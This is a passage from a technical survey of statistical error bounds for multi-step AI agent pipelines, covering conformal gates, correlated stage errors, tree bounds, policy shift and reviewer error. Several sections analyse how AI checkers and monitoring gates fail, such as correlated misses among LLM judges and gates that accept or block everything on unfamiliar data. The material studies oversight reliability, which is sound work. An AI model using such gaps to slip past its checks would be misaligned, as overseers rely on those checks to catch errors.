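The guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not for a system that stops at the first round whose set contains a single option, because each extra round is another chance to settle on a wrong option. Wang and colleagues report the measured accuracy of this stopping rule, without a guarantee.

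### Finding the stage that failed

A gate on the final output does not show which stage caused an error. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2025), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, split the error into two parts for pipelines that predict numbers. In one of their examples, the pipeline first forecasts supply-chain conditions and then uses the forecast to predict used-car prices.

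Suppose a car sells for $20,000. Given the true supply conditions, the second model would have predicted $19,600, an error of $400. Given the forecast conditions, it predicts $18,500, an error of $1,500. The method assigns $400 to the second stage and the difference, $1,100, to the first. The total error is never larger than the sum of the two parts, so the designer can calibrate a limit for each part and add the two limits. If the first part exceeds its limit with probability at most c and the second with probability at most d, the resulting interval contains the true price with probability at least 1 − c − d.

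This is the union bound again, so the interval will often be wider than one calibrated directly on the total error. It also requires the true intermediate value for every calibration case. The split can mislead because it compares the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. If the forecast had raised the prediction to $20,400, both errors would be $400, and the split would attribute none of the error to the first stage, even though that stage had shifted the prediction by $800.

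For model cascades, where at most one stage accepts each question, Sun and colleagues test every stage against its own error budget on separate held-out questions and use the cascade only if all stages pass. On a set of school maths problems with a total budget of 25%, the three stages' estimated error contributions added up to 18.2%, but the third stage narrowly failed the test against its own budget of 3.07%. It had accepted 11 wrong answers among 384 questions, and would have passed with ten. The test shows which stage to fix, but here it rejected a cascade whose estimated total error was well within the limit.

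The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it can certify | Where it can intervene | What it reveals about the failing stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the largest stage score | All stages' sets contain the right answer, if calibration scores right answers | At any stage | Which stage's score was too high |
| Gate on the final output | Few runs are both accepted and wrong | At the end | Nothing |
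| Gate on a debate's pooled belief | The set contains the right answer at a preset round | After that round | Nothing about which model went wrong |
| Two-part error interval | The interval contains the true value | At the end | How much error each stage typically adds |
| Separate checks in a cascade | Few questions get an accepted wrong answer | At each stage, and before deployment | Which stage exceeded its budget |

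Stopping a run early can save a lot of computing time. In Kotte's pipeline, entity recognition takes 9.5 of the 107.6 milliseconds per input, so stopping there saves about 91%. Continuing the run after a person corrects the first stage is harder to justify, because the second stage would receive an input that PASC's calibration runs did not contain. To allow this, the designer would have to calibrate each stage on correct upstream outputs, as KnowNo does.

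A final-output gate needs only one label per run, so it suits drafts and answers that nobody uses until the gate accepts them. It is a poor fit for the invoice agent if the payment goes out before the last step. The owner of a pipeline without such early actions can combine the two approaches by certifying the final output and logging every stage's score. The logged scores give some idea of where to look after a failure and use none of the error budget.

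## When errors at different steps occur together

In the earlier example of 1,000 invoice runs, ten steps that each go wrong 1% of the time can make anywhere from 1% to 10% of runs fail, depending on how often errors fall in the same runs. In general, for steps with error rates p₁, …, p_T,

> max(p₁, …, p_T) ≤ P(run fails) ≤ p₁ + … + p_T.

The lower limit holds because a run fails whenever its least reliable step fails, and the upper limit is the union bound. To narrow this range, the owner has to measure how often errors at different steps occur together.

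### Two steps

Let q₁₂ be the overlap, meaning the probability that steps 1 and 2 both go wrong in the same run. Adding the two error rates counts those runs twice, so subtracting the overlap once gives the exact answer:

> P(run fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂.

Studies often report a correlation ρ instead, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. It converts to an overlap as follows:

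> q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂) ).

For example, Li measured an average correlation of 0.298 between the two stages of the network-security pipeline. With a 5% error rate at each step, the overlap is 0.25% + 1.42% = 1.67%, so 8.3% of runs fail. Independent steps would give 9.75%. Here is the full range for two 5% steps:

| Correlation | Both steps wrong | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| −0.053 (lowest possible) | 0% | 10% |
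| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.298 | 1.67% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Rare errors seldom coincide even when they are independent, so their correlation can be only slightly negative. Compared with independence, dependence can raise the failure rate here by only a quarter of a percentage point, but can also cut the rate nearly in half.

Correlation is an awkward measure of overlap between errors when error rates differ. If one step fails in 1% of runs and another in 9%, the correlation can't exceed 0.32, even if every error at the first step coincides with one at the second. Li therefore recommends measuring the overlap directly. The overlap remains meaningful even when a step almost never fails, and it has an exact confidence limit. A guarantee has to use the *lower* confidence limit, because overestimating the overlap would make the bound too optimistic.

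### Three or more steps

With three steps, subtracting all the pairwise overlaps from the sum of the error rates can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose three steps go wrong in exactly the same 5% of runs. The error rates add up to 15%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero, although 5% of runs fail.

The mistake is easy to see in a single run, which ought to count once if it fails:

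| Errors in the run | Times counted in the sum | Pairs subtracted | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The net count is never too high, so the formula gives a lower limit on the failure rate. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) lists it as the second Bonferroni inequality. Li calculates that if the steps split a 10% error budget equally and every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.298, the formula would stop giving a positive number at eight steps.

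A valid upper limit subtracts only some of the overlaps. Draw each step as a dot, then link pairs of dots until the links connect all of them without forming a loop. Mathematicians call this a spanning tree, and for T steps it always has T−1 links. The bound, which Hunter published in 1976, is

> P(run fails) ≤ (p₁ + … + p_T) − (the overlaps qᵢⱼ on the tree's T−1 links).

The proof counts errors within a run again:

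1. Take a run with N errors, where N is at least 1, and look only at the links that join two failed steps.
2. The tree has no loops, so these links have none either. Without a loop, N dots can have at most N−1 links between them.
3. N minus the number of these links is therefore at least 1. In a run without errors, it is 0.
4. Now average over all runs. N averages to the sum of the error rates, and the number of links averages to the sum of the tree's overlaps. The failure rate is at most the difference.

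Suppose the invoice agent gets the supplier, the purchase order and the account each wrong in 5% of runs. Errors in supplier and order coincide in 3% of runs, order and account in 2%, and supplier and account in 1%. The best tree uses the two largest overlaps and gives an upper limit of 15% − 3% − 2% = 10% on the share of runs with at least one error. Subtracting all three overlaps would give 9%, which is correct only if no run contains all three errors.

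For longer tasks, Kruskal's algorithm finds the best tree. It goes through the overlaps from largest to smallest and adds each link unless it would close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses this method to calculate a limit on the risk over a robot's whole route. It also tries a simpler tree that links each time step to the next. This can give a looser limit, but it would suit an agent whose owner has compared only neighbouring steps.

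Li proves that the owner can safely choose the tree after seeing the data if the confidence limits hold for all error rates and all pairwise overlaps at once, because the bound then holds for every possible tree.

### What pairwise data cannot settle

Even exact knowledge of every error rate and every pairwise overlap can leave the failure rate open. Li gives an example with three steps. These are two ways in which errors could fall across 100 runs, with each kind of run spread evenly over the steps:

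| Errors in the run | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 runs | 4 runs |
| One | 0 | 69 |
| Two | 69 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 27 |
| **Runs that fail** | **73** | **96** |

In both patterns, each step fails in 50 runs and each pair of steps fails together in 27, so the correlation between any two steps' failures is 0.08. Comparing steps two at a time therefore cannot distinguish the patterns, but all three steps fail together in 4 runs in A and 27 in B.

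Li also shows that the possible range for these figures runs from 73% to 96%. The tree bound gives 50 + 50 + 50 − 27 − 27 = 96%, so no method could get a lower upper limit from the same pairwise data. With more than three steps, the tree bound may not be the lowest possible upper limit. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives an example in which a linear program, a type of optimisation that can search all error patterns consistent with the data, improves on it. However, the number of patterns doubles with each added step.

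The problem in this example, which has 50% error rates, also arises with rare errors in long tasks. Suppose ten steps each go wrong in 1% of runs, and errors at any two steps have a correlation of 0.298. The end-to-end error rate can be from 2.7% to 7.3%. At the low end, every failed run contains three or four errors. At the high end, 0.3% of runs go wrong at all ten steps, and every other failed run contains a single error. An owner with labelled complete runs can avoid the problem by counting the failed runs directly.

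### Association

A chain can fail more often than it would with independent steps, even when errors at every pair of steps are positively correlated. A chain of three independent steps with 50% error rates fails in 87.5% of runs, while pattern B, whose pairwise correlations are all positive, fails in 96%.

A stronger condition called association does guarantee it. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, developed it to study machines made of many parts. Let Zₜ be 1 if step t goes wrong and 0 otherwise. The errors are associated if

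> Cov( f(Z₁, …, Z_T), g(Z₁, …, Z_T) ) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when another step goes wrong. Cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation.

Pairwise correlation compares only two steps at a time, but association must also hold for combinations such as "step 2 or step 3 goes wrong". In pattern B, step 2 or step 3 goes wrong in 73 of the 100 runs, but in only 27 of the 50 runs (54%) in which step 1 goes wrong. An error at step 1 therefore makes a further error less likely, so the errors are not associated. With only two steps there are no such combinations, and Esary and colleagues show that a non-negative correlation is enough for association.

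If errors are associated, a run with no errors so far is at least as likely as an average run to get the next step right, so the hazard hₜ is at most pₜ. This is the condition the product form requires, so a chain with associated errors fails no more often than one with independent errors and the same per-step error rates. An owner who can justify association can therefore use the product form without calibrating each gate on a fresh batch of runs.

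Pairwise measurements can't establish that errors are associated, so the justification has to come from understanding how the errors arise. Esary and colleagues prove that independent quantities are associated, and that functions which never decrease in those quantities are associated too. So if a step goes wrong when an invoice's difficulty plus some independent noise passes a limit, the errors at different steps are associated. This could describe an agent that struggles with badly scanned invoices at every step.

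The argument fails if steps compete for a limited resource. For example, an agent with a fixed number of tool calls may do one step carefully and then rush another. Joag-Dev and Proschan study this opposite kind of dependence, which also occurs in sampling without replacement, in *Negative Association of Random Variables*. If every failed run contains exactly one corrupted file, and a randomly chosen step has to read it, then errors never coincide and the union bound is exact.

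When errors are rare, wrongly assuming association makes little difference. For ten steps with a 1% error rate each, the product form gives an end-to-end limit of 9.56%, and if association fails, the union bound still limits the true rate to 10%. Even if every pair of steps were exactly independent, the rate could reach 9.91%. This figure is the tree bound, which *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* proves is the lowest possible limit in this case.

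### Overlap in a real two-stage pipeline

In an August 2026 study, Li measured how much errors overlap in practice in a two-stage pipeline. The first stage sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests. The second stage picks one of four variants of the attack, for example by identifying the software tool behind it. Li ran the pipeline with six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two public datasets and at three coverage targets. Li tested each of these 36 configurations on five random splits of the data and gave both stages the same error budget.

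| Target | Average trajectory coverage | Lowest of 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

These figures cover only the kinds of attack traffic that the second stage can label. They don't show how the pipeline would handle normal traffic, which makes up most of what a security team sees.

The overlap depended heavily on the task. The first dataset below contains denial-of-service attacks on servers, and the second contains probing of internet-connected devices. All figures are for the 90% target:

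| | Server attacks | Device probing |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, stages 1 and 2 | 4.7% and 5.4% | 3.4% and 3.4% |
| Runs with at least one miss | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Average correlation | 0.013 | 0.583 |
| Range over the six models | −0.042 to 0.049 | 0.145 to 0.780 |

The overall average of 0.298 describes neither task well. For server attacks, misses at the two stages were almost independent, and the union bound was nearly exact. For device probing, the stage miss rates summed to 6.8%, but only 4.8% of runs had a miss because some runs had misses at both stages. The rest of the gap between 4.8% and the 10% budget arose because each stage missed less often than its 5% budget allowed.

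Li also put the error budgets and each measured correlation into a slightly simplified version of the two-step formula. The average estimate was 8.6%, compared with 10% for the union bound and an actual rate of 7.3%. The estimate is not a guarantee, and with Llama 3 on server attacks, 10.6% of runs contained a miss, about 0.8 percentage points more than estimated.

Most misses in this study came from empty prediction sets rather than wrong answers, so the correlations mostly measure how often both gates would stop on the same piece of traffic. Confident wrong answers, which a gate would accept, could occur together more or less often.

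### Where the overlap came from

The two stages might miss on the same traffic because they share a model or because some traffic is hard for any model. To separate these explanations, Li kept the traffic the same but used a different model for the second stage, testing all 30 ordered pairs of different models. As a control, Li used one model for both stages but shuffled the second stage's results so that the paired results no longer came from the same traffic.

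| Pairing | Server attacks | Device probing |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at both stages | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| Different models | 0.028 | 0.509 |
| Same model, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.006 |

(The same-model figure for device probing differs from the 0.583 above because the random splits differed.)

Using a different model barely changed the correlation, while shuffling removed it. Li concludes that the overlap comes from inputs that are hard for every model. The data support this as the main cause, but they don't rule out some effect from sharing a model. For device probing, that effect could account for up to about 30% of the total covariance, based on the confidence interval. Li also trained all six models on the same labelled examples, so a gap in those examples could have made the same traffic hard for all of them.

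### A correlation created by the labels

An earlier version of the same experiment led to the opposite conclusion, with an average correlation of 0.78. Its second stage named the attack technique from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Li had derived these technique labels from the first stage's categories with a fixed table, and a check of 20,958 samples showed that the second label was always a renaming of the first.

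Labels like these force errors to coincide. Suppose one stage predicts a fine label, such as the exact attack tool, and another predicts the coarse category that the tool belongs to. If the two prediction sets are consistent with each other, a set that contains the right tool implies a set that contains the right category. Every miss on the category is then also a miss on the tool. With miss rates p_c for the coarse label and p_f for the fine one, the overlap equals p_c and the correlation is

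> ρ = √( p_c(1−p_f) / (p_f(1−p_c)) ).

Miss rates of 2% and 5% give a correlation of 0.62, regardless of what the models have learned. A one-to-one renaming gives a correlation of exactly 1. Li's average was lower, perhaps because the two stages' prediction sets were not always consistent. One model also reached 0.780 in the corrected experiment, by coincidence.

The artefact made the benefit of measuring dependence look much larger than it was. The estimated failure rate was 37% below the union bound in the old version and 14% below it after Li replaced the second task with a real one. The apparent effect of using the same model at both stages also disappeared.

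The invoice agent could have the same problem. If company rules assign one approver to each budget account, a wrong account always produces a wrong approver, and the two errors will look strongly correlated. But the agent makes only one decision, which is the choice of account. The owner should replace the approver step with a table lookup and give the error budget for both steps to the account step.

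Li tested only two stages. The tree bound and the other results for three or more steps are mathematically proven, but Li did not test them on a real pipeline.

### Redundant checkers

Shared failures help a chain because a run that has already failed can't fail again. They hurt a system with backups, which fails only if every part fails. With two 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.298, the same overlap of 1.67% has these effects:

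| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: at least one step is wrong | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Two checkers: both are wrong | 0.25% | 1.67% |

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 5% of wrong payments. If their misses were independent, one wrong payment in 400 would get past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, about one in 60 would.

Language models that check other models' work often have much more strongly correlated errors than this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent errors. The average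 correlation was 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three equally accurate judges whose errors were independent.

A common summary converts the average correlation ρ between n judges into an effective number of independent votes:

> effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree,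 so these accuracy figures are low for current models and are a poor guide to accuracy on easier checks.

Choosing checkers from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.40 between leading models from the same company and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and a different kind of AI judge tended to err in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading models raised majority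 accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-model panel.

Kohli found that item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. This seems to conflict with Li's conclusion about hard inputs, probably because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. Hossain and colleagues tried two measures based on models. Adjusting for items that weaker models found hard left the correlation between leading models at about 0.47, but adjusting for items that other leading models found hard reduced it to 0.28. Items that are hard for one leading model are apparently often hard for the others, even when people or weaker models find them easy.

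The average correlation can also fall when it should rise. Hossain and colleagues reversed the trusted labels on 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where a group of judges with a shared bias already backed the answer that became wrong. Only 79% of the majority decisions that passed a filter for strong agreement were then right, compared with 90% when they reversed the same share of labels independently of this bias. Yet the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. As with the three-step patterns, pairwise figures did not capture how the group behaved together. Lin and colleagues call for rules that explicitly estimate dependence when combining several agents' answers, but a single average is evidently not enough for this.

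An agent with a checker at every step combines both structures. Fewer runs fail if the remaining errors cluster together, but more fail if the checker misses the same cases that the agent gets wrong. Suppose the invoice agent is wrong 5% of the time at each of ten steps. If the checker misses 8% of those errors, 0.4% remain per step, and the union bound limits failed runs to 4%. If it misses 64%, as the leading judges' shared errors would suggest, 3.2% remain per step and the limit rises to 32%. The agent's owner should therefore test the checker on outputs that the agent got wrong, since its accuracy on all outputs could be the same in both cases.

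## When one step changes what later steps see

Each error rate so far describes the runs of one particular agent. Because an agent's actions determine its later inputs, changing an early step can make an error rate measured at a later step inaccurate. Suppose the invoice agent's purchase-order gate misses the right order in 1% of runs when the agent has found the right supplier, and in 40% when it hasn't. If the supplier is wrong in 1% of runs, the gate's overall miss rate is about 1.4%. The owner then loosens the supplier gate to save reviewers' time, and the supplier is now wrong in 10% of runs. The purchase-order gate hasn't changed, but its miss rate rises to 4.9%.

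A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, including any gates. Runs under a new policy are generally not exchangeable with runs under the old one, so a threshold calibrated on old runs loses its guarantee. A designer can either calibrate on runs that don't depend on the policy or correct for the change in policy.

### Why KnowNo's proof survives

KnowNo, the robot planner that calibrates one threshold on the worst step of each run, takes the first approach. Ren and colleagues calibrate it only on runs in which every action is correct. The correct run for a new task doesn't depend on what the robot does, so changing the policy can't make that run less like the calibration runs.

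If the help is accurate, the robot follows this correct path until it reaches a step whose prediction set lacks the right action. The probability that a task's correct run contains such a step is at most ε. The bound already counts all such tasks as failures, so it holds whatever inputs come later.

Random events in the environment, such as a slow server, don't invalidate the guarantee if they occur in the same way in the calibration runs. But the proof assumes a single correct path, accurate help, and actions that work as planned.

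### Several correct paths

When several actions are acceptable, KnowNo's calibration covers only one branch, so the guarantee no longer applies if a person picks a different acceptable option. A designer who doesn't want to restrict people's answers could score every branch. Each decision point would be given the model's confidence in the acceptable action it rates highest, and the lowest of these values in the tree would determine the run's score. Any acceptable answer would then lead to a decision point covered by calibration. For a robot that may pick up three blocks in any order, this means labelling 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 decision points instead of three. Scoring more branches can only lower the cutoff, so the robot would also ask for help more often, and for long tasks the tree quickly becomes too large to label.

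### When people answer wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always give the right answer when it is available. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong with probability at most h, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The error bound then needs one extra term:

1. Take the first step at which the actual run leaves the correct path. Every failed run has such a step.
2. If the prediction set at that step lacks the right action, the task belongs to the share ε that the bound already counts.
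3. If the set contains the right action, the robot must have asked, and the person must have answered wrongly. At step t, this has probability at most h × P(question at step t).
4. Adding these terms over all steps gives h times the expected number of questions.

> P(run fails) ≤ ε + h × (expected number of questions per run).

The calculation holds however the questions cluster. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, the robot made three decisions per run and asked for help with 58% of them, or 1.74 questions per run on average. If h = 2%, human error adds 2% × 1.74 = 3.5 percentage points, which raises the limit on failed plans from 25% to 28.5%.

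In longer tasks, human error can take up most of the limit. The table returns to the ten-step agent with two possible answers per step, and again assumes that h = 2%:

| Total miss rate of the gates | Questions per run | Added by human error | Limit on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 7.4% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 6.0 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
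| 0% | 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Asking reviewers more often reduces errors only up to a point. If the less likely answer in a case has probability c, asking about that case prevents an error with probability c but introduces one with probability up to h. Once c falls below h, the agent should act without asking. No threshold brings the limit for this agent below about 12.8%, so an owner who needs 10% has to improve the model or the reviewers.

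The value of h has to be estimated on the questions the agent asks, which are the hard ones. KnowNo also shows people the options in order of the model's confidence, which may tempt a busy reviewer to accept the first. The owner could estimate h by mixing in questions with known answers. If reviewers answer 150 of these without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on their average error rate is about 2%. That average might not reveal that a reviewer gets worse after a long series of questions.

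### Failed actions and unnoticed mistakes

A correct plan can also fail in execution. If a robot drops an item, the next prompt describes a scene that did not occur in any calibration run. The argument about the first departure applies here too, so if each action fails with probability at most f, these failures add at most f times the expected number of actions to the end-to-end error. With three actions and f = 1%, that is at most 3 percentage points.

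The designer can avoid this extra term by leaving execution failures in the calibration runs and labelling the right response to each. For example, if the accounting system times out, the right next action is labelled "try again", and the timeout counts as part of the correct path. This works as long as timeouts are as common in deployment as in calibration.

Wrong choices by the agent are different, because correct runs never contain them. Suppose the invoice agent opens the wrong supplier's record, finds no matching order and could still recover by going back. The bound on failed runs still holds, because this run counts as failed whether or not the agent recovers. But "go back" was never the right action in a calibration run, so nothing guarantees that the gate will keep it in the set or that the agent will ask for help. A 10% limit on failed ten-step runs allows all ten steps to be wrong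 in every failed run.

An owner who wants the error bound to account for recoveries has to measure how often they happen in real runs. The recovery rate also depends on the acceptance policy, because a looser gate lets through different mistakes.

### Longer runs, new thresholds and new models

A run longer than any calibration run has steps that calibration never scored. If steps are independent and equally hard, a threshold that allows 10% of three-step runs to fail allows 19% of six-step runs and 30% of ten-step runs to fail. The later steps of a long task may also be harder, for example because the prompt has grown. A simple precaution is to hand the run to a person once it reaches the length of the longest calibration run.

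Changing the threshold is much less of a problem. Correct runs don't depend on it, so the owner can choose a new ε and calculate a new threshold from the same labelled runs. An owner who calibrated on the agent's own past runs can't do this, because the old threshold helped determine what those runs contained.

A new model needs new scores, even if the task is unchanged. If each step has one right action, the new model can rescore the situations already recorded. In KnowNo, however, the language model also writes the answer options, so someone has to check which of the new options is right. If several actions are acceptable, the new model may rank them differently and follow a branch that nobody has recorded.

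### Gates on unfamiliar data

When Li reused old thresholds on another network's traffic, nearly all the prediction sets were empty and none contained the right label, even where the model's top answer was right 78% of the time. The models had made near-certain predictions on familiar traffic, so calibration had set very strict thresholds. One model's threshold kept only labels with at least 98.8% confidence, but on the new traffic the model's confidence in the right label never exceeded 86.6%.

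The few non-empty sets are more worrying. The test with the most had roughly 86 among 2,000 pieces of traffic, and all of those sets contained only wrong labels.

Empty sets are also a useful warning because the owner can count them without knowing the right answers. Every empty set is a miss, so at a 10% miss rate, no more than about 10% of sets should be empty on average.

The same kind of change had the opposite effect on the PASC text pipeline, which accepted every tweet and Wikipedia sentence with thresholds set on news text. In Kotte's experiment, separate gates accepted only 64.8% of the tweets and 59.0% of the Wikipedia sentences. These figures are acceptance rates, whereas Li's tests counted real misses.

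The difference probably comes from the thresholds. Li's were so strict that almost nothing unfamiliar could pass, while PASC's was loose enough to let everything through. An alarm triggered by rejections would have gone off in Li's tests but not in Kotte's, whether or not the pipeline's answers were right. Neither experiment involved an agent changing its own inputs, but together they show that when inputs change, a gate can block almost everything or accept everything.

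### Reweighting old data

Some methods correct for a new policy by giving more weight to past cases that the new policy would produce more often. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines the setting for many of them, in which new inputs may depend on the data collected so far, but the relationship between an input and its right answer stays fixed. For the invoice agent, a new policy could change which documents the agent opens, but not which account a document belongs to.

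Suppose an old version of the agent paid 10% of invoices at once and sent the rest for approval, while a new version splits them evenly:

| Action | Old share | New share | Weight (new ÷ old) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10% | 50% | 5 | 20% |
| Send for approval | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 2% |

The old version was wrong 3.8% of the time. By reweighting its records, the owner can estimate before deployment that the new version would be wrong 11% of the time. In practice the shares would vary from invoice to invoice, so each record would get its own weight.

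Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use such weights to limit how far a new policy may move from a safe old one. They cap the new probability of each action at β times its old probability, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. They start with a small β and raise it as long as the weighted error estimate, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, stays within the tolerance. If the invoice owner tolerates 8% errors and we ignore that allowance, β can rise to 2.5, and the agent then pays a third of invoices immediately.

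The owner must know the probability of every action under both policies and start with a policy whose error rate is already within the tolerance. The mix of incoming tasks also has to stay the same. The proved limit on the error rate is the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much replacing one calibration example can change β. Computing the exact weights takes too long, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

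In a simulated design task modelled on proteins, more than 80% of the unrestricted policy's proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept that share near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, it sometimes found slightly better designs than the unrestricted policy, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

An agent's run raises two further difficulties. Each action changes the next input, so the designer would have to treat the whole run as one action and multiply the weights of its steps. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the run gets a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Reweighting also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. This can happen in agents with fixed gates, where a new threshold can change an action's probability from 0 to 1.

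Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, handle agents that choose each new data point after seeing the earlier results. They prove that a weighted version of conformal prediction is valid for any process whose probabilities the designer can calculate. Computing the exact weights requires going through every order in which the data could have arrived. Long sequences have too many orders for this, so the paper's practical version uses only the last few steps.

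In ten rounds of simulated protein design, correcting for the last three or four steps kept coverage on target, while coverage fell below target with standard conformal prediction and with a one-step correction. Some prediction intervals were infinitely wide, and in that case an agent would have to ask a person. The guarantee covers each round separately, so a designer would still need the union bound to cover a whole run.

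### Bounding how the environment reacts

Designers of robots that move among people often can't calculate how likely a person's reaction is, but they may be able to limit how strong it is. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that keeps a safety distance based on how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. A change in how the car drives also changes how pedestrians walk, so the old distance may be too small.

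The method alternates between driving and recalibrating. In each round, it measures the radius that contains the required share of complete paths under the current policy, then adds a margin for the effect of the next policy change. In a test with simulated drones, the first radius was 8 metres, and calibration showed that 1.31 metres would have been enough. The designers assumed that each metre of change in the radius could shift the other drones' paths by at most 0.6 metres. The next radius was therefore 3.82 metres, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 metre.

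The pedestrian simulation shows why the margin matters. With 1,000 fresh runs per round and a 90% target, the full method kept coverage on target. When the method recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell close to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the policy had stopped changing much. The drone test was less demanding because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way, so all the methods avoided collisions.

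The guarantee covers whole paths, as an end-to-end bound must, but it requires a safe starting radius, fresh runs after every update and a reliable limit on the environment's reactions. An owner would probably struggle to find such a limit for a language-model agent, because changing one word in a search can bring up entirely different documents.

Related methods make similar assumptions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates prediction errors separately in different regions of the input space, and widens each bound according to the region's size and a limit on how quickly errors can change within it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits how much a policy update can change the scores of a team of agents. It also notes that an earlier method, which recalibrates repeatedly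 until the policy settles, has a proof of convergence but no proof that each update is safe.

### Correcting the threshold during use

Instead of predicting the effect of a policy change, an agent can adjust its threshold as people supply right answers. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Whenever a person supplies the right action, the program updates the threshold:

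> new threshold = old threshold + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction set lacked the right action and 0 otherwise, γ controls the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. With α = 10%, γ = 0.05 and p = 10%, a miss raises the threshold by 0.45 and a hit lowers it by 0.05. Dividing by p makes up for the steps where nobody answers.

The average miss rate approaches α over time, even if the agent's own actions keep changing its inputs. This holds only on average over which answers happen to arrive, because the threshold can't adjust for misses that nobody reports. In a test with a robot arm, a person switched from wiping in straight lines to zigzags. The robot's uncertainty rose, and it asked for help more often than a robot that relied on disagreement between several models.

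The designer has to know p, and p must not depend on whether the set missed. A finance department that hears about invoices mainly when a supplier complains would violate the second condition, because most of its feedback would be about errors.

The guarantee is also weak for any single run. If a task has ten steps and the long-run miss rate is 1% per step, then at most 10% of runs will contain a miss in the long run, by the counting argument behind the union bound. But the early runs could all fail while the threshold adjusts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot deployments are finite, so they may end before the long-run average takes effect.

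## How errors compound in measured AI agents

The methods described so far limit how often an agent's steps go wrong. Researchers have also measured how often steps fail in practice and how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

The simplest model gives every step the same hazard p, the probability of a first error at that step. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability

> P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ.

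An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard, or chance of failure, is 1% at every step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, the 80% horizon is 22 steps and the 99% horizon is a single step. A smaller hazard lengthens all three in proportion, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

### The half-life model and its revision

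METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In 2025 it reported that the 50% horizon of leading agents, the task length at which they succeed half the time, had doubled every seven months. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. Under a constant hazard, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of human task time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

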